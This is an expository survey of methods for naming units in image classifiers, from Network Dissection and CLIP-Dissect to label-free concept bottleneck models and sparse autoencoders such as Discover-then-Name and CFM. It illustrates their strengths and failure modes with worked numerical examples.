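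The experiment also showed a weakness of relying on top-activating images. Judging by its top images, one mixture of units seemed to detect heads consistently, but its IoU over the whole probe set was lower than that of the best single unit.

### What happens when named units are removed

Bau and colleagues ran the ski-resort experiment for each of 365 kinds of scene, removing the 20 units that mattered most to that scene. Accuracy at telling the scene from the others fell to 53.0% on average, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the other 492 units lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. The units that mattered to many kinds of scene also matched their names best.

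Single units can also matter to particular classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removing a unit for beds from AlexNet lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points on waterfalls and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer affected accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class.

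A loss of 23 points on one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, and some researchers had relied on overall accuracy when they judged highly selective units unimportant. A unit's name helps predict which classes will lose accuracy when the unit is removed, but as in the ski-resort experiment, this does not show that the name's exact wording is right.

### A concept missing from the labels

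Network Dissection can only choose among concepts that somebody has labelled. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit for any other concept will score badly. Such a unit may also get the wrong name, as Bykov, Kopf and colleagues showed with a related method in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023). Their method named one unit in a network trained on ImageNet "African chameleon".

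Some ImageNet classes contain many photographs with Chinese watermarks. Bykov and colleagues therefore added 100 images to the probe set, half overlaid with Chinese text and half with Latin text. The unit's name changed to "Chinese text", with a nearly perfect score. A unit with that name was also among the three with the largest weights for the class "carton", so a wrong name would hide the classifier's misplaced reliance on Chinese text to recognize cartons.

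Adding the missing concept solves the problem for that concept, but somebody has to suspect it first. In this case, earlier studies had already reported the watermarks. The systems in the next section use a longer list of words, which makes more names available without new labels, but the right name may still be missing.

### A word that is too coarse

Unit B in the toy example got the name "branch" with an IoU of 0.042. Suppose that 15,000 of the 21,000 branch pixels are green and include only 50 of the marked pixels, while the other 6,000 include 1,000. The description "branch AND NOT green" then has an IoU of 1,000 / (5,000 + 6,000 − 1,000) = 0.10, which is more than twice as high, and it shows that the unit responds mainly to bare branches.

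In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) search for such descriptions automatically. Their program starts with single concepts, keeps the ten best, extends each with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, and again keeps the ten best. For the 512 units in a scene classifier's last convolutional layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with descriptions of up to ten concepts.

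One unit's name, "bullring", had an IoU of 0.05. The longer description, which included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and several other sports grounds but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17. A bullring was thus one example of what the unit detected.

Mu and Andreas then read the descriptions of 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 69% described a meaningful combination and 31% showed a polysemantic unit. In about a third of the meaningful cases, the words had no obvious connection. A unit described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detected vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The longer description gave a person enough clues to find the missing name, which a single word would not have done.

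The higher scores are partly a product of the search. A search that allows up to ten concepts can still return just one, so allowing more can hardly lower the best score, and some of the gain may come from coincidences in the probe set. Even at an IoU of 0.099, the marked and labelled areas share only about a tenth of their combined area. A different test gives better evidence. Mu and Andreas used the descriptions to choose patches to paste into images, and the patches changed the network's answers in predictable ways.

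### A match that could be chance

With over a thousand candidate names, some concept will overlap a little with almost any unit. Bykov and colleagues criticise Network Dissection for reporting low scores without checking whether they could be coincidences. Their method, INVERT, uses a score called AUC, which is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random image without it.

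If a unit's activations are 0.9 and 0.4 for two images with crests, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for three without, there are six pairs to compare. The crested image has the higher activation in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A unit unrelated to crests would score 0.5 on average. The Mann–Whitney test shows how likely a given AUC would be by chance. In one example, a poor name for a unit had a p-value of 0.35, while the names that INVERT found all had p-values below 0.005.

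INVERT needs labels only for whole images, not for pixels, so it also works on units that give a single number per image, like those in the Sarkar framework. It can combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

Bykov and colleagues tested the names on the output units of trained classifiers, where the right name is known because each unit stands for one class. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named 73% to 87% of the units correctly, while Network Dissection named about 19% correctly. This comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage because it relies on where in an image a unit responds, which these output units do not show. On two networks that assign a class to every pixel, both methods were right at least 95% of the time.

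Passing the significance test is weak evidence that a name fits a unit. INVERT's ImageNet vocabulary has 1,473 entries (1,000 classes and 473 broader categories), so on average about 74 would pass at the usual 5% level even if the unit were unrelated to all of them. And with 50,000 images, even a very slight preference for a concept can be statistically significant.

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) counts a unit's name as confirmed if the unit is active for at least 80% of pictures found by searching for that name. Of 64 units, 32 had confirmed names, and 29 of these also passed the Mann–Whitney test. A unit with a confirmed name can still respond to many other pictures. The unit named "snowy mountain" was active for 95% of pictures of snowy mountains, but also for 53% of other pictures. A later section covers how precise unit names are.

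### Different probe sets, different names

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection twice on the same scene classifier, using two parts of Broden as probe sets, first ADE20k (19,733 images) and then Pascal (10,103 images). Of the 123 units named in both runs, about half got very different names (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the supplement).

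| Unit | Name from ADE20k (IoU) | Name from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |
| 435 | Runway (0.071) | Airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |
| 446 | Pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

Some of these units could be polysemantic, in which case both names might be right. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that both names scored above 0.04 on the same probe set for only 7 of the 69 units. However, the two collections use different words, which weakens this check. For example, ADE20k labels buses "autobus", so "bus" scores zero there whatever the unit responds to.

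Unit 257's result nevertheless depends on the images. The method keeps only the best match, so "autobus" can't have scored higher than 0.042 on ADE20k, although "bus" reached 0.279 on Pascal. A likely reason is that the method sets its threshold to mark the same share of any probe set. If the images contain few buses, most of the marked area has to lie on other things, and even a good bus detector gets a low score for buses.

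The Pascal and ADE20k image collections differ a great deal. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the classifier's training images, and offer a way to measure the resemblance. They kept the classifier's internal features and retrained only its last layer on the probe images to imitate the original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions 75.7% of the time for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal. An explanation limited to the labelled concepts could hardly do better, since the retrained layer could use all of the network's features.

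A probe set that resembles the classifier's usual images makes the names more relevant to those images. It does not help name a feature that nobody has labelled in either set, such as the Chinese watermarks.

### Searching a network by text

With SemanticLens, a user can start from a word and look for the units that match it. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, build the search in four steps:

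1. For each unit, collect about 30 top-activating images and crop each to the part that contributed most to the unit's activation.
2. Turn each crop into a vector with a vision-language model similar to CLIP, and average the vectors. Every unit now has one vector in the same space as texts.
3. Turn the user's query, such as "watermark", into a vector.
4. Rank the units by their similarity to the query, minus their similarity to an empty text.

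The subtraction removes similarity that any text would have. The same procedure can name units from a list, and a unit gets no name if its best score is too low. Fraunhofer HHI, where the researchers developed the system, provides a public demo.

In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a search for "person" turned up one unit that responds to hijabs and another that responds to dark skin. The dark-skin unit contributed to the answer "steel drum", which could make the classifier unfair. A search for "watermark" also turned up a match. Earlier researchers had found such units more or less by accident.

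However, a search always returns something, so the user has to judge whether the results fit the query. The query "Hamburg" returned units whose images show harbours and ships, which Dreyer and colleagues describe as a representation of the whole city. Units for harbours in general would explain the result equally well.

Averaging also works poorly for polysemantic units, because the average of vectors for dogs, violins and oceans may be close to none of them. Cropping can also leave in features that merely accompany the concept. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) addresses this second problem by pairing each top image with a similar one that activates the unit only weakly. A vision-language model then describes what the top images show and the paired images lack.

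The units without a name can be the most informative. Dreyer and colleagues looked at the unnamed units that mattered for the class "ox" and found units for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear in photographs of oxen. They then generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox, and the classifier put "ox" among its five most likely answers for over half of them. For all 26 other classes audited, the classifier used background or otherwise irrelevant concepts.

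Dreyer and colleagues also searched a classifier that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and found units for plasters, rulers and reddened skin. Because of such names, they removed 40 of the 512 units in the layer before the output. This slightly improved accuracy on clean photographs, but adding a red tint to photographs of other skin conditions still lowered accuracy by more than 20%. The search had evidently missed some of what responded to red skin in the network. Retraining the classifier on images with artefacts added at random worked much better.

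## Label-free concept bottleneck models: names from a keyword list

Network Dissection can only name a unit after something that people have labelled in pictures. CLIP removes this limit because it can score how well any word matches any photograph. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) used CLIP to choose names from the 20,000 most common English words, without labelled images. They and others then used the same idea to build concept bottleneck models without human concept labels.

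### Finding the word that follows a unit's activations

CLIP-Dissect has three steps:

1. Score every probe image against every word in the vocabulary with CLIP.
2. Run the same images through the network and record each unit's activation, averaged over all positions in the image.
3. Give each unit the word whose scores best follow its activations.

In this invented example, the unit detects stripes, and the vocabulary has three words.

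| Image | Activation | Score for "stripes" | Score for "zebra" | Score for "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Striped shirt | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Brown horse | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Lake | 0.0 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Correlation is a simple measure of how well two columns follow each other. It is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated columns. The activations have a correlation of 0.98 with "stripes", 0.75 with "zebra" and −0.19 with "horse", so the unit is correctly named "stripes". If "stripes" were missing from the list, the unit would be named "zebra". Anyone who checked that name would find a zebra as the top-activating image and a fairly high correlation, with no sign that a better word was missing.

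The method can choose the wrong word even when the right one is in the list. Oikarinen and Weng report that it named an early unit in a ResNet-152 "zebra", although the unit probably detects stripes. It named another unit "underwater" that probably detects blue, and human annotators made the same mistake. A third unit responds to white backgrounds, which the method missed entirely.

In practice, plain similarity measures work badly because they give too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng's preferred measure uses only the 100 top-activating images. For each image x, it turns CLIP's scores into probabilities p(t | x) that add up to 1 over the whole vocabulary. The score for a word t is then

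Σ log(1 + mᵢ(p(t | xᵢ) − 1)) − log p(t)

The weight mᵢ falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. If it were exactly 1, each term in the sum would be log p(t | xᵢ), and a single image that didn't fit could rule out a word. Slightly lower weights reduce the effect of such an image. The last term subtracts a measure of how well the word fits the top images of the layer's units in general, so that a vague word isn't chosen for every unit.

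The method's accuracy depends heavily on the vocabulary. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output units of a ResNet-50, where the right names are the ImageNet classes. With those class names as the vocabulary, the method named 95% of the units exactly right. The average similarity between the chosen name and the class, where 1 means they have the same meaning, was 0.97 with the class names, 0.53 with the 20,000 common words and 0.42 with 3,000 words. For hidden units, no vocabulary is known to contain the right names.

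CLIP-Dissect depends less on the probe set than Network Dissection does. When Oikarinen and Weng used CIFAR-100 as the probe set, which has no pictures of birds, CLIP-Dissect still correctly named 22 of 59 output units for bird species. It identified the unit for the little blue heron because CLIP's scores for that bird rose and fell on the same pictures as the unit's activations.

Two evaluators compared the names given to hidden units with the ten images that activated each unit most, and judged about 65.5% of the names to fit, counting "maybe" as half. Crowdworkers rated the names 3.57 out of 5 on average, but they rated words picked at random from the vocabulary 2.61, so a middling rating is weak evidence that a name is right.

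### From a word list to a classifier

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reversed the procedure by choosing the words first and then training one unit for each. Ordinary concept bottleneck models are trained the same way, except that here CLIP's scores replace the human labels.

The words come from the language model GPT-3. For each class, the researchers ask it for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For "goldfish", the answers include a bright orange colour and a long, flowing tail. Each prompt includes two worked examples, which influence the style of the answers. GPT-3 produces the lists from text, so they favour features that people write about, and at this stage they don't depend on what the classifier can detect.

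Five filters then shorten the list. The table shows their effect on the 177 concepts for CIFAR-10.

| Reason for deletion | Examples of deleted concepts | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Too similar to a class name | "a cat", "vehicle", "animal" | 164 |
| Too similar to another concept | "a street", because of "a road" | 154 |
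| Low CLIP scores on the training images | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| Trained unit does not follow CLIP's scores well enough | "a wheel", "a house" | 142 |

The first filter excludes any property that takes a long phrase to describe, however useful. The fourth filter removed "legs" from a dataset full of horses, deer and dogs, so a low CLIP score is poor evidence that a concept is absent. The researchers chose the cut-offs mainly by trial and error, looking for the most useful and explainable models, so the final list also reflects what they found reasonable.

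Each unit computes a weighted sum of an existing network's features. The method then trains the weights so that the unit's activations follow CLIP's scores for its word. To compare the activations with the scores, it standardizes each set to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes every entry, and takes the cosine similarity. Cubing makes extreme values count most. In the example above, it changes the match with "stripes" to 0.82 and with "zebra" to 0.73. The last filter deletes units below 0.45, so this unit would pass under either name.

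The unit learns whatever CLIP associates with the word, including things that often accompany the concept in captioned pictures. If CLIP gives blue images high scores for "underwater", the unit learns to do the same.

Finally, a linear layer predicts the class, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Oikarinen and colleagues keep 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class and found that the decisions were still interpretable at that level. For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also supported the prediction. Users can also intervene to correct a mistake. When the model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, setting the unit "a hat" to zero corrected the answer.

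With 211 concepts, the model classified 74.3% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 76.7% for the original network. The method was also the first of its kind to work on ImageNet. Crowdworkers rated how well the names of the model's 4,505 ImageNet units fit their top images, and the average was 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for units of the original network named with CLIP-Dissect. Four of the researchers also rated a sample without knowing which model each unit came from. Their ratings averaged 3.66 for the concept model and 3.30 for the original network.

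Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's errors come from missing concepts. For example, telling two snake species apart may depend on fine patterns that are hard to put into words. Adding such a concept would require a phrase for it and a CLIP model that scores the phrase correctly.

### Why random words can classify birds

Accuracy hardly depends on whether the list is sensible. The CIFAR-10 model was right 86.6% of the time without any filters and 86.3% of the time with all five. But in the unfiltered model, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", which restate the class without explaining it. When GPT-3 generated a new list for ImageNet, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, although explanations of the same photographs could cite different concepts.

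In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced the descriptions with random phrases of one to five English words. On the birds, 512 random phrases were as good as 512 descriptions from GPT-3. Accuracy fell only a little with 256 phrases but sharply with 64. Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" did worse than random words when there were many phrases and better when there were few.

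This happens because CLIP's score for a phrase is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image's vector, and enough different sums determine all of those numbers, whatever the phrases mean. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, a and b, and a unit called "piano" outputs 2a + b while a unit called "Tuesday" outputs a − b. A classifier can then compute 3a + 6b as 3 × "piano" − 3 × "Tuesday". Random phrases tend to give very different sums, so together they preserve most of the information in the vector. The sums for "red wings" and "yellow wings" are similar, so the second adds less information to the first.

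Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version of this. Take a network whose features are d numbers, and add k units with random weights. Let w be the weights of any linear classifier on the original features. The best linear classifier on the random units can imitate it with an expected squared error of at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The k random units cover k of the d dimensions, which on average contain a share k/d of the squared length of w. Only the rest is lost. With 512 features, that is seven eighths for 64 units, half for 256 units and nothing for 512.

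Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model has 4,505 units computed from 2,048 features. Without a limit on the final layer, the model could probably reproduce any linear classifier on those features, whatever the units were called. This is an extreme form of leakage, so high accuracy alone is not evidence that the names are correct.

### Limiting the number of effective concepts

Random units work well in combination, so one remedy is to restrict how many each class may use. Srivastava and colleagues define the *number of effective concepts* as the average number of non-zero weights per class:

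NEC = (1/C) × (number of non-zero weights in the final layer)

where C is the number of classes. They recommend comparing models at a value of five, which also makes explanations short enough to read. The table gives accuracy at that value for random units, the label-free model, and their own model, VLG-CBM.

| Images | Underlying network | Random units | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
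| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| Birds | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds | ResNet-18 trained on birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

With the limit of five, meaningful units score higher than random ones in the first three rows, though only narrowly for the label-free model on the birds. In the last row, random units beat the label-free model by 15 points. This is probably because the network had already learned to separate the 200 species, so five well-chosen mixtures of its features are often enough to recognise one. Accuracy is therefore not a reliable test of names, even with this limit. Comparing the model with random units on the same features is more informative.

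The limit does make short explanations more faithful to the model. Many systems show a user only the few concepts that contributed most. Srivastava and colleagues checked how well so few concepts account for predictions on the birds by deleting all but the five largest weights for each species. This changed 49% of the label-free model's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, another model with concepts written by a language model. It changed only 0.1% of the predictions of VLG-CBM, which already had the limit.

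VLG-CBM also replaces CLIP's scores with an object detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. A concept counts as present if the detector finds it with enough confidence, and VLG-CBM drops any phrase the detector never finds. This removes concepts such as "loud music", which Srivastava and colleagues found in the label-free model's lists. LaBo's explanations also included something a photograph can't show, a bird's "high, thin 'peeps'".

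The detector's labels also have problems. It found 97% of the bird attributes that the human labels marked as present, but about 28% of its detections disagreed with those labels. It also searches each training photograph only for concepts that the language model listed for that photograph's class. If the list for cardinals includes a crest and the list for blue jays doesn't, every blue jay gets the label "no crest", and training rewards the crest unit for telling the two species apart. The majority vote on the original bird labels had a similar effect.

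### Describing units in free text

A language model can also write a description of a unit from scratch, which avoids the fixed list. Describe-and-Dissect, which Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) present in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, works like this:

1. Collect the unit's top-activating images, including crops around the regions that activate it.
2. Have one model write a caption for each image, and have GPT-3.5 summarise what the captions share in five candidate descriptions.
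3. Have an image generator draw ten pictures for each candidate, run them through the network, and choose a description whose pictures activate the unit strongly and resemble its original top images.

The third step tests the name on new pictures, which may lack things that only happened to appear with the concept in the earlier ones. For ResNet-50, crowdworkers rated Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions 4.15 out of 5 on average, against 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect's, and chose them as the best of four methods' descriptions 51% of the time. However, the workers compared the descriptions with top-activating images that Describe-and-Dissect had selected, so the ratings are little evidence of how well the descriptions fit weaker activations.

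Bai and colleagues also tried replacing the captions with single words from the list of 20,000. For output units, which stand for objects that mostly have short names, the similarity to the correct class names hardly changed (0.459 with captions, 0.447 with words). The researchers found single words much more limiting for hidden units.

Free-text descriptions still depend on the probe set. In a network that classifies satellite photographs by land use, Bai and colleagues found that 42% of the units in one late layer had descriptions about fishing. Removing all of these units did not change the accuracy for any class, whereas removing the 30% of units described as pink or purple cut accuracy from 95.3% to 24.3%. The probe set included everyday photographs, so "fishing" may well describe what the fishing units respond to in pictures the classifier never has to classify.

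Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, object that fixed lists limit names to what the user expects. They arrange a unit's top images in a grid and ask GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, what the pictures have in common. For the output unit for tench, a kind of fish, GPT-4V returned "people holding fish", which is a better clue than the class name to what the classifier may rely on. But GPT-4V gave the units for three kinds of shark the same name, "sharks", so free text can also be too coarse.

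Before asking GPT-4V, the method takes the top 50 images and keeps the 36 that are most alike according to CLIP. This makes a single clear answer more likely, but it can hide that a unit is polysemantic. If a unit responds to both dogs and violins, the grid may contain no violins.

To check a name, Hoang and colleagues have a language model list closely related concepts and an image generator draw pictures of the named concept and the related ones. The score is the share of pairs in which the picture of the named concept activates the unit more strongly. One unit named "nfl team merchandise" scored 0.984 against alternatives such as tennis merchandise. This test is harder than a comparison with random pictures, which might differ from the named concept in many ways. But it covers only alternatives that the language model can put into words and the generator can draw.

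### Adding locations and levels of detail

Oikarinen and colleagues' model gives each concept one value for the whole image, so a user can't tell which part of the image produced the value for "hat". *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) adds locations with a model called SALF-CBM. For each point on a grid, Benou and Riklin Raviv make a copy of the training image with a red circle at that point, which directs CLIP to that region, and use CLIP to score the copy against each word. The scores for each word form a map, which one of the model's units learns to reproduce. The model then condenses each map into one value, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class from these values, as before.

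A user can mark a region and see which concepts are strongest there, or raise and lower a concept in one place to see whether the prediction changes. The maps can expose some wrong names, such as a "hat" unit that responds to a strainer's handle. They help less when the wrong concept occupies the same place as the right one. On a photograph of a zebra, maps for "stripes" and "zebra" would cover much the same area. The word list comes from the same GPT-3 prompts and similar filters, so it still lacks concepts that have no common description.

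Later models refine the maps. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) points out that SALF-CBM shows where a concept is but does not directly show how much each region contributes to the final prediction. Its model divides the image into meaningful regions and combines their evidence. *SL-CBM* (2026) produces maps for classes as well as concepts, and encourages the concept maps to agree with the values used for classification.

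Other work organises concepts by level of detail. An earlier coarse-to-fine model has one set of concepts for the whole image and another for small patches. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) contrasts this with a hierarchy among the classes, in which a model might first recognise a woodpecker and then its species. This could keep explanations from mixing broad features with fine ones, but each level still needs suitable words for its concepts.

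CLIP's labels remain a weak point. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes them as noisy and often incomplete, and reports tests of models trained with as few as 3% of them. In these tests, a simulated user corrects the model's concepts by entering CLIP's labels as the true values. An improvement after correction shows that the model works well with CLIP's labels, which may differ from what a person would see in the image.

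*AnyBottle* (2026), among the newest of these models, replaces the language model's long list with a pool of concepts that another method has found in a network's activations without labels. It adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that best accounts for the bottleneck's current mistakes compared with an ordinary classifier. The finished model can use a few concepts for easy images and more for hard ones. Because the concepts come from activations, naming them is again a separate step.

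## Sparse autoencoders: finding concepts first and naming them afterwards

A word list written in advance can include concepts that a network cannot detect and omit ones that it relies on. With sparse autoencoders, researchers first split the network's activations into a large set of units, then look for words to name them. The technique became popular through work on language models in 2023, and image classifiers built on it appeared a year later.

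### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

One version of CLIP turns an image into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder multiplies this vector by a set of weights and replaces negative results with zero, which gives the activations of, say, 8,192 units. Each unit has its own *dictionary vector* of 1,024 numbers. The decoder approximates the original vector by multiplying each dictionary vector by its unit's activation and adding up the results.

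If a is the original vector, â the rebuilt one and h₁ to hₘ the activations, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(h₁ + … + hₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity, so only a few units are active for each image. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Training needs images but no labels.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, and three units have the dictionary vectors (1, 0) for "crest", (0, 1) for "orange breast" and (0.6, 0.8) for "barred wing". A photograph with the vector (0.6, 0.8) has two perfect reconstructions: 0.6 × "crest" plus 0.8 × "orange breast", or 1 × "barred wing". The activations add up to 1.4 in the first and 1 in the second, so the second has the lower loss. Three concepts can share two numbers this way, which is why researchers hope sparse autoencoders can undo superposition and replace polysemantic units with simpler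 ones. But a bird with a crest and an orange breast could have the same vector, and the "barred wing" reconstruction would still have the lower loss.

Sparsity therefore doesn't guarantee that a unit matches a human concept. Small changes in the sparsity setting, the number of units or the random starting weights can also produce very different dictionaries that rebuild the activations about equally well, as Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*. They suggest using a supervised concept bottleneck as a partial check. If that model has learned a direction for "crest", a few of the autoencoder's dictionary vectors should add up to roughly the same direction. Failing this test on many familiar concepts would cast doubt on the whole dictionary, though a pass would be little evidence about units for which nobody has a label.

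### Discover-then-Name

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, built a classifier on such units in three stages:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's vectors for about three million web images.
2. They gave each unit the word whose CLIP text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the unit's dictionary vector, choosing from the 20,000 most common English words.
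3. They trained a linear classifier on the units' activations, with a penalty on large weights. The same units served for every classification task.

The second stage, naming, works because each dictionary vector is what the decoder would output if only that vector's unit were active. The vector can therefore be compared with a word's CLIP vector as if it came from an image. CLIP-Dissect instead has to compare activations with word scores over a set of probe images.

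With the version of CLIP whose vectors have 1,024 numbers, the classifier reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet. A *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's vectors, reached 73.3%, and the label-free bottleneck reached 67.5%. The classifier's accuracy does not depend on the names given to its concepts, as in the toy bird classifier.

The names depend heavily on the vocabulary. Two units were named "bridge", though one responds to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added those two phrases to the vocabulary, each unit got the correct name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities that each have a famous bridge of the matching type. A user who saw "lisbon" in an explanation would have little reason to think the unit responds to suspension bridges.

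In a small survey, 22 people looked at twelve top-activating images for each of 15 autoencoder units and 9 of CLIP's original units. They rated the autoencoder's units as more consistent and better named. Units whose dictionary vector was far from every word scored worst, which suggests that some of them match no human concept. The survey's instructions include such a unit, which is named "specified" and whose images share no visible theme.

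A harder test used photographs in which people had labelled 102 attributes of the scene. The labels and the attributes found by the units overlapped by 18.3%. Scoring the attributes directly with CLIP, without the units, gave 22.0%.

In the most informative test, Rao and colleagues intervened on a classifier they had trained on the Waterbirds dataset, with five units per class. In the training photographs, land birds always appear against land and waterbirds against water, but the test photographs also include the opposite combinations. After training, they kept only the units named after birds ("sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks") and removed the rest, such as "forest" and "beach".

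| Test photographs | All ten units | Only bird units | Only other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Land birds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |

The names helped to separate useful units from misleading ones. But with only bird units left, the classifier recognised 91.4% of waterbirds on water but only 71.3% of those on land. If "gull" and "ducks" responded only to birds, the background should matter much less. These units probably also respond to water, as one would expect if CLIP learned the words from captioned photographs of gulls at sea. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and mention a "plane" unit that is active for an airport terminal.

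### CFM: units for patches, from broad to specific

Discover-then-Name represents the whole image with one vector, so it can't show where a concept is. It also has trouble separating things that usually appear together, such as cows and fields. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) trains the autoencoder on individual image patches instead. The model is called a "concept foundation model" because the same units are used to classify images, outline objects and write captions.

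CLIP divides each photograph into a grid of 14 × 14 patches and computes a vector for each. These vectors are noisy, so the researchers smooth them by averaging over patches that have similar representations in DINO, a network trained on images without labels or captions. Without smoothing, the average score for outlining objects fell from 41.4% to 28.3%. Both CLIP's layers and the smoothing mix information between patches, so a patch's vector contains information from elsewhere in the image. A heat map of a unit's activations shows which patches have matching vectors, but the evidence may lie partly outside those patches.

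The autoencoder has 8,192 units and was trained on roughly two billion patches. Training keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, an average of 12 per patch, and sets the others to zero rather than penalising activity.

The units form six nested groups. The first contains about 65 units, and each later group is larger, up to about 4,400 in the last. Training rebuilds every patch vector six times, first from group 1 alone, then from groups 1 and 2, and so on. The loss is the sum of the six errors:

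‖a − â₁‖² + ‖a − â₂‖² + … + ‖a − â₆‖²

where âⱼ is the vector rebuilt from the first j groups. The first 65 units have to rebuild every patch as well as they can without help, which pushes them towards broad concepts. Later groups reduce the error further by adding detail. Researchers call such autoencoders "Matryoshka" models, after Russian nesting dolls.

In the finished model, the units account for about 73% of the variation in the patch vectors. A classifier that uses only the units loses the rest.

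### Finding a unit's parents

The nested groups sort units from broad to specific but don't show which specific unit belongs to which broad one. Wittenmayer and colleagues work this out from the patches in which units are active together. For a possible parent i and child j, they compute

Cᵢⱼ = (total activation of j in patches where i is also active) / (total activation of j in all patches)

and treat i as a parent of j if the result is at least 0.75. Suppose a "sailboat" unit is active in four patches, with activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a "boat" unit is active in the first three. Then C is 9/10 = 0.9, and "boat" becomes a parent of "sailboat". In the other direction, most of the boat unit's activation comes from ferries and tankers, so the value is low.

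The researchers set the threshold at the lowest value where they saw no spurious children when they looked through the results. A unit can have several parents. For example, "military vehicle" comes under both "motor car" and "military service". The rule only measures co-occurrence, so it doesn't distinguish between kinds of a thing, parts of it and looser associations. "Alloy wheels" comes under "motor car", and "solar panel" under "electricity".

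### Naming a unit together with its parents

The nested training makes units harder to name. A specific unit only has to add what its parents leave out, so its dictionary vector alone may not resemble any sensible word. The vector for one unit that responds to baked potatoes was closest to the word "Inspiron", a brand of laptop.

Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore add the parents' vectors before they look for a word. If pⱼ is the unit's dictionary vector, b a constant vector that the decoder always adds, and t(v) the text vector of a word v, the unit gets the word with the highest value of

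cos(b + pⱼ + Σ pᵢ, t(v))

where the sum runs over the unit's parents. In practice they also weight each vector by how active its unit typically is in the child's 30 strongest patches, and give less weight to parents with a lower C.

In a toy example with b = 0, the parent "potatoes" has the vector (1, 0) and its child has (0, 1). The text vectors are (0.71, 0.71) for "baked potato" and (−0.2, 0.98) for "Inspiron". The child's vector alone is closer to "Inspiron", with a similarity of 0.98, than to "baked potato", with 0.71. Adding the parent's vector gives (1, 1), which is closer to "baked potato", with a similarity of 1, than to "Inspiron", with 0.55.

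The formula also passes mistakes on. A wrong parent shifts the child's name towards the wrong topic, and a dominant parent can outweigh what is specific to the child. The second problem may be why several units related to sun loungers got names that were too general.

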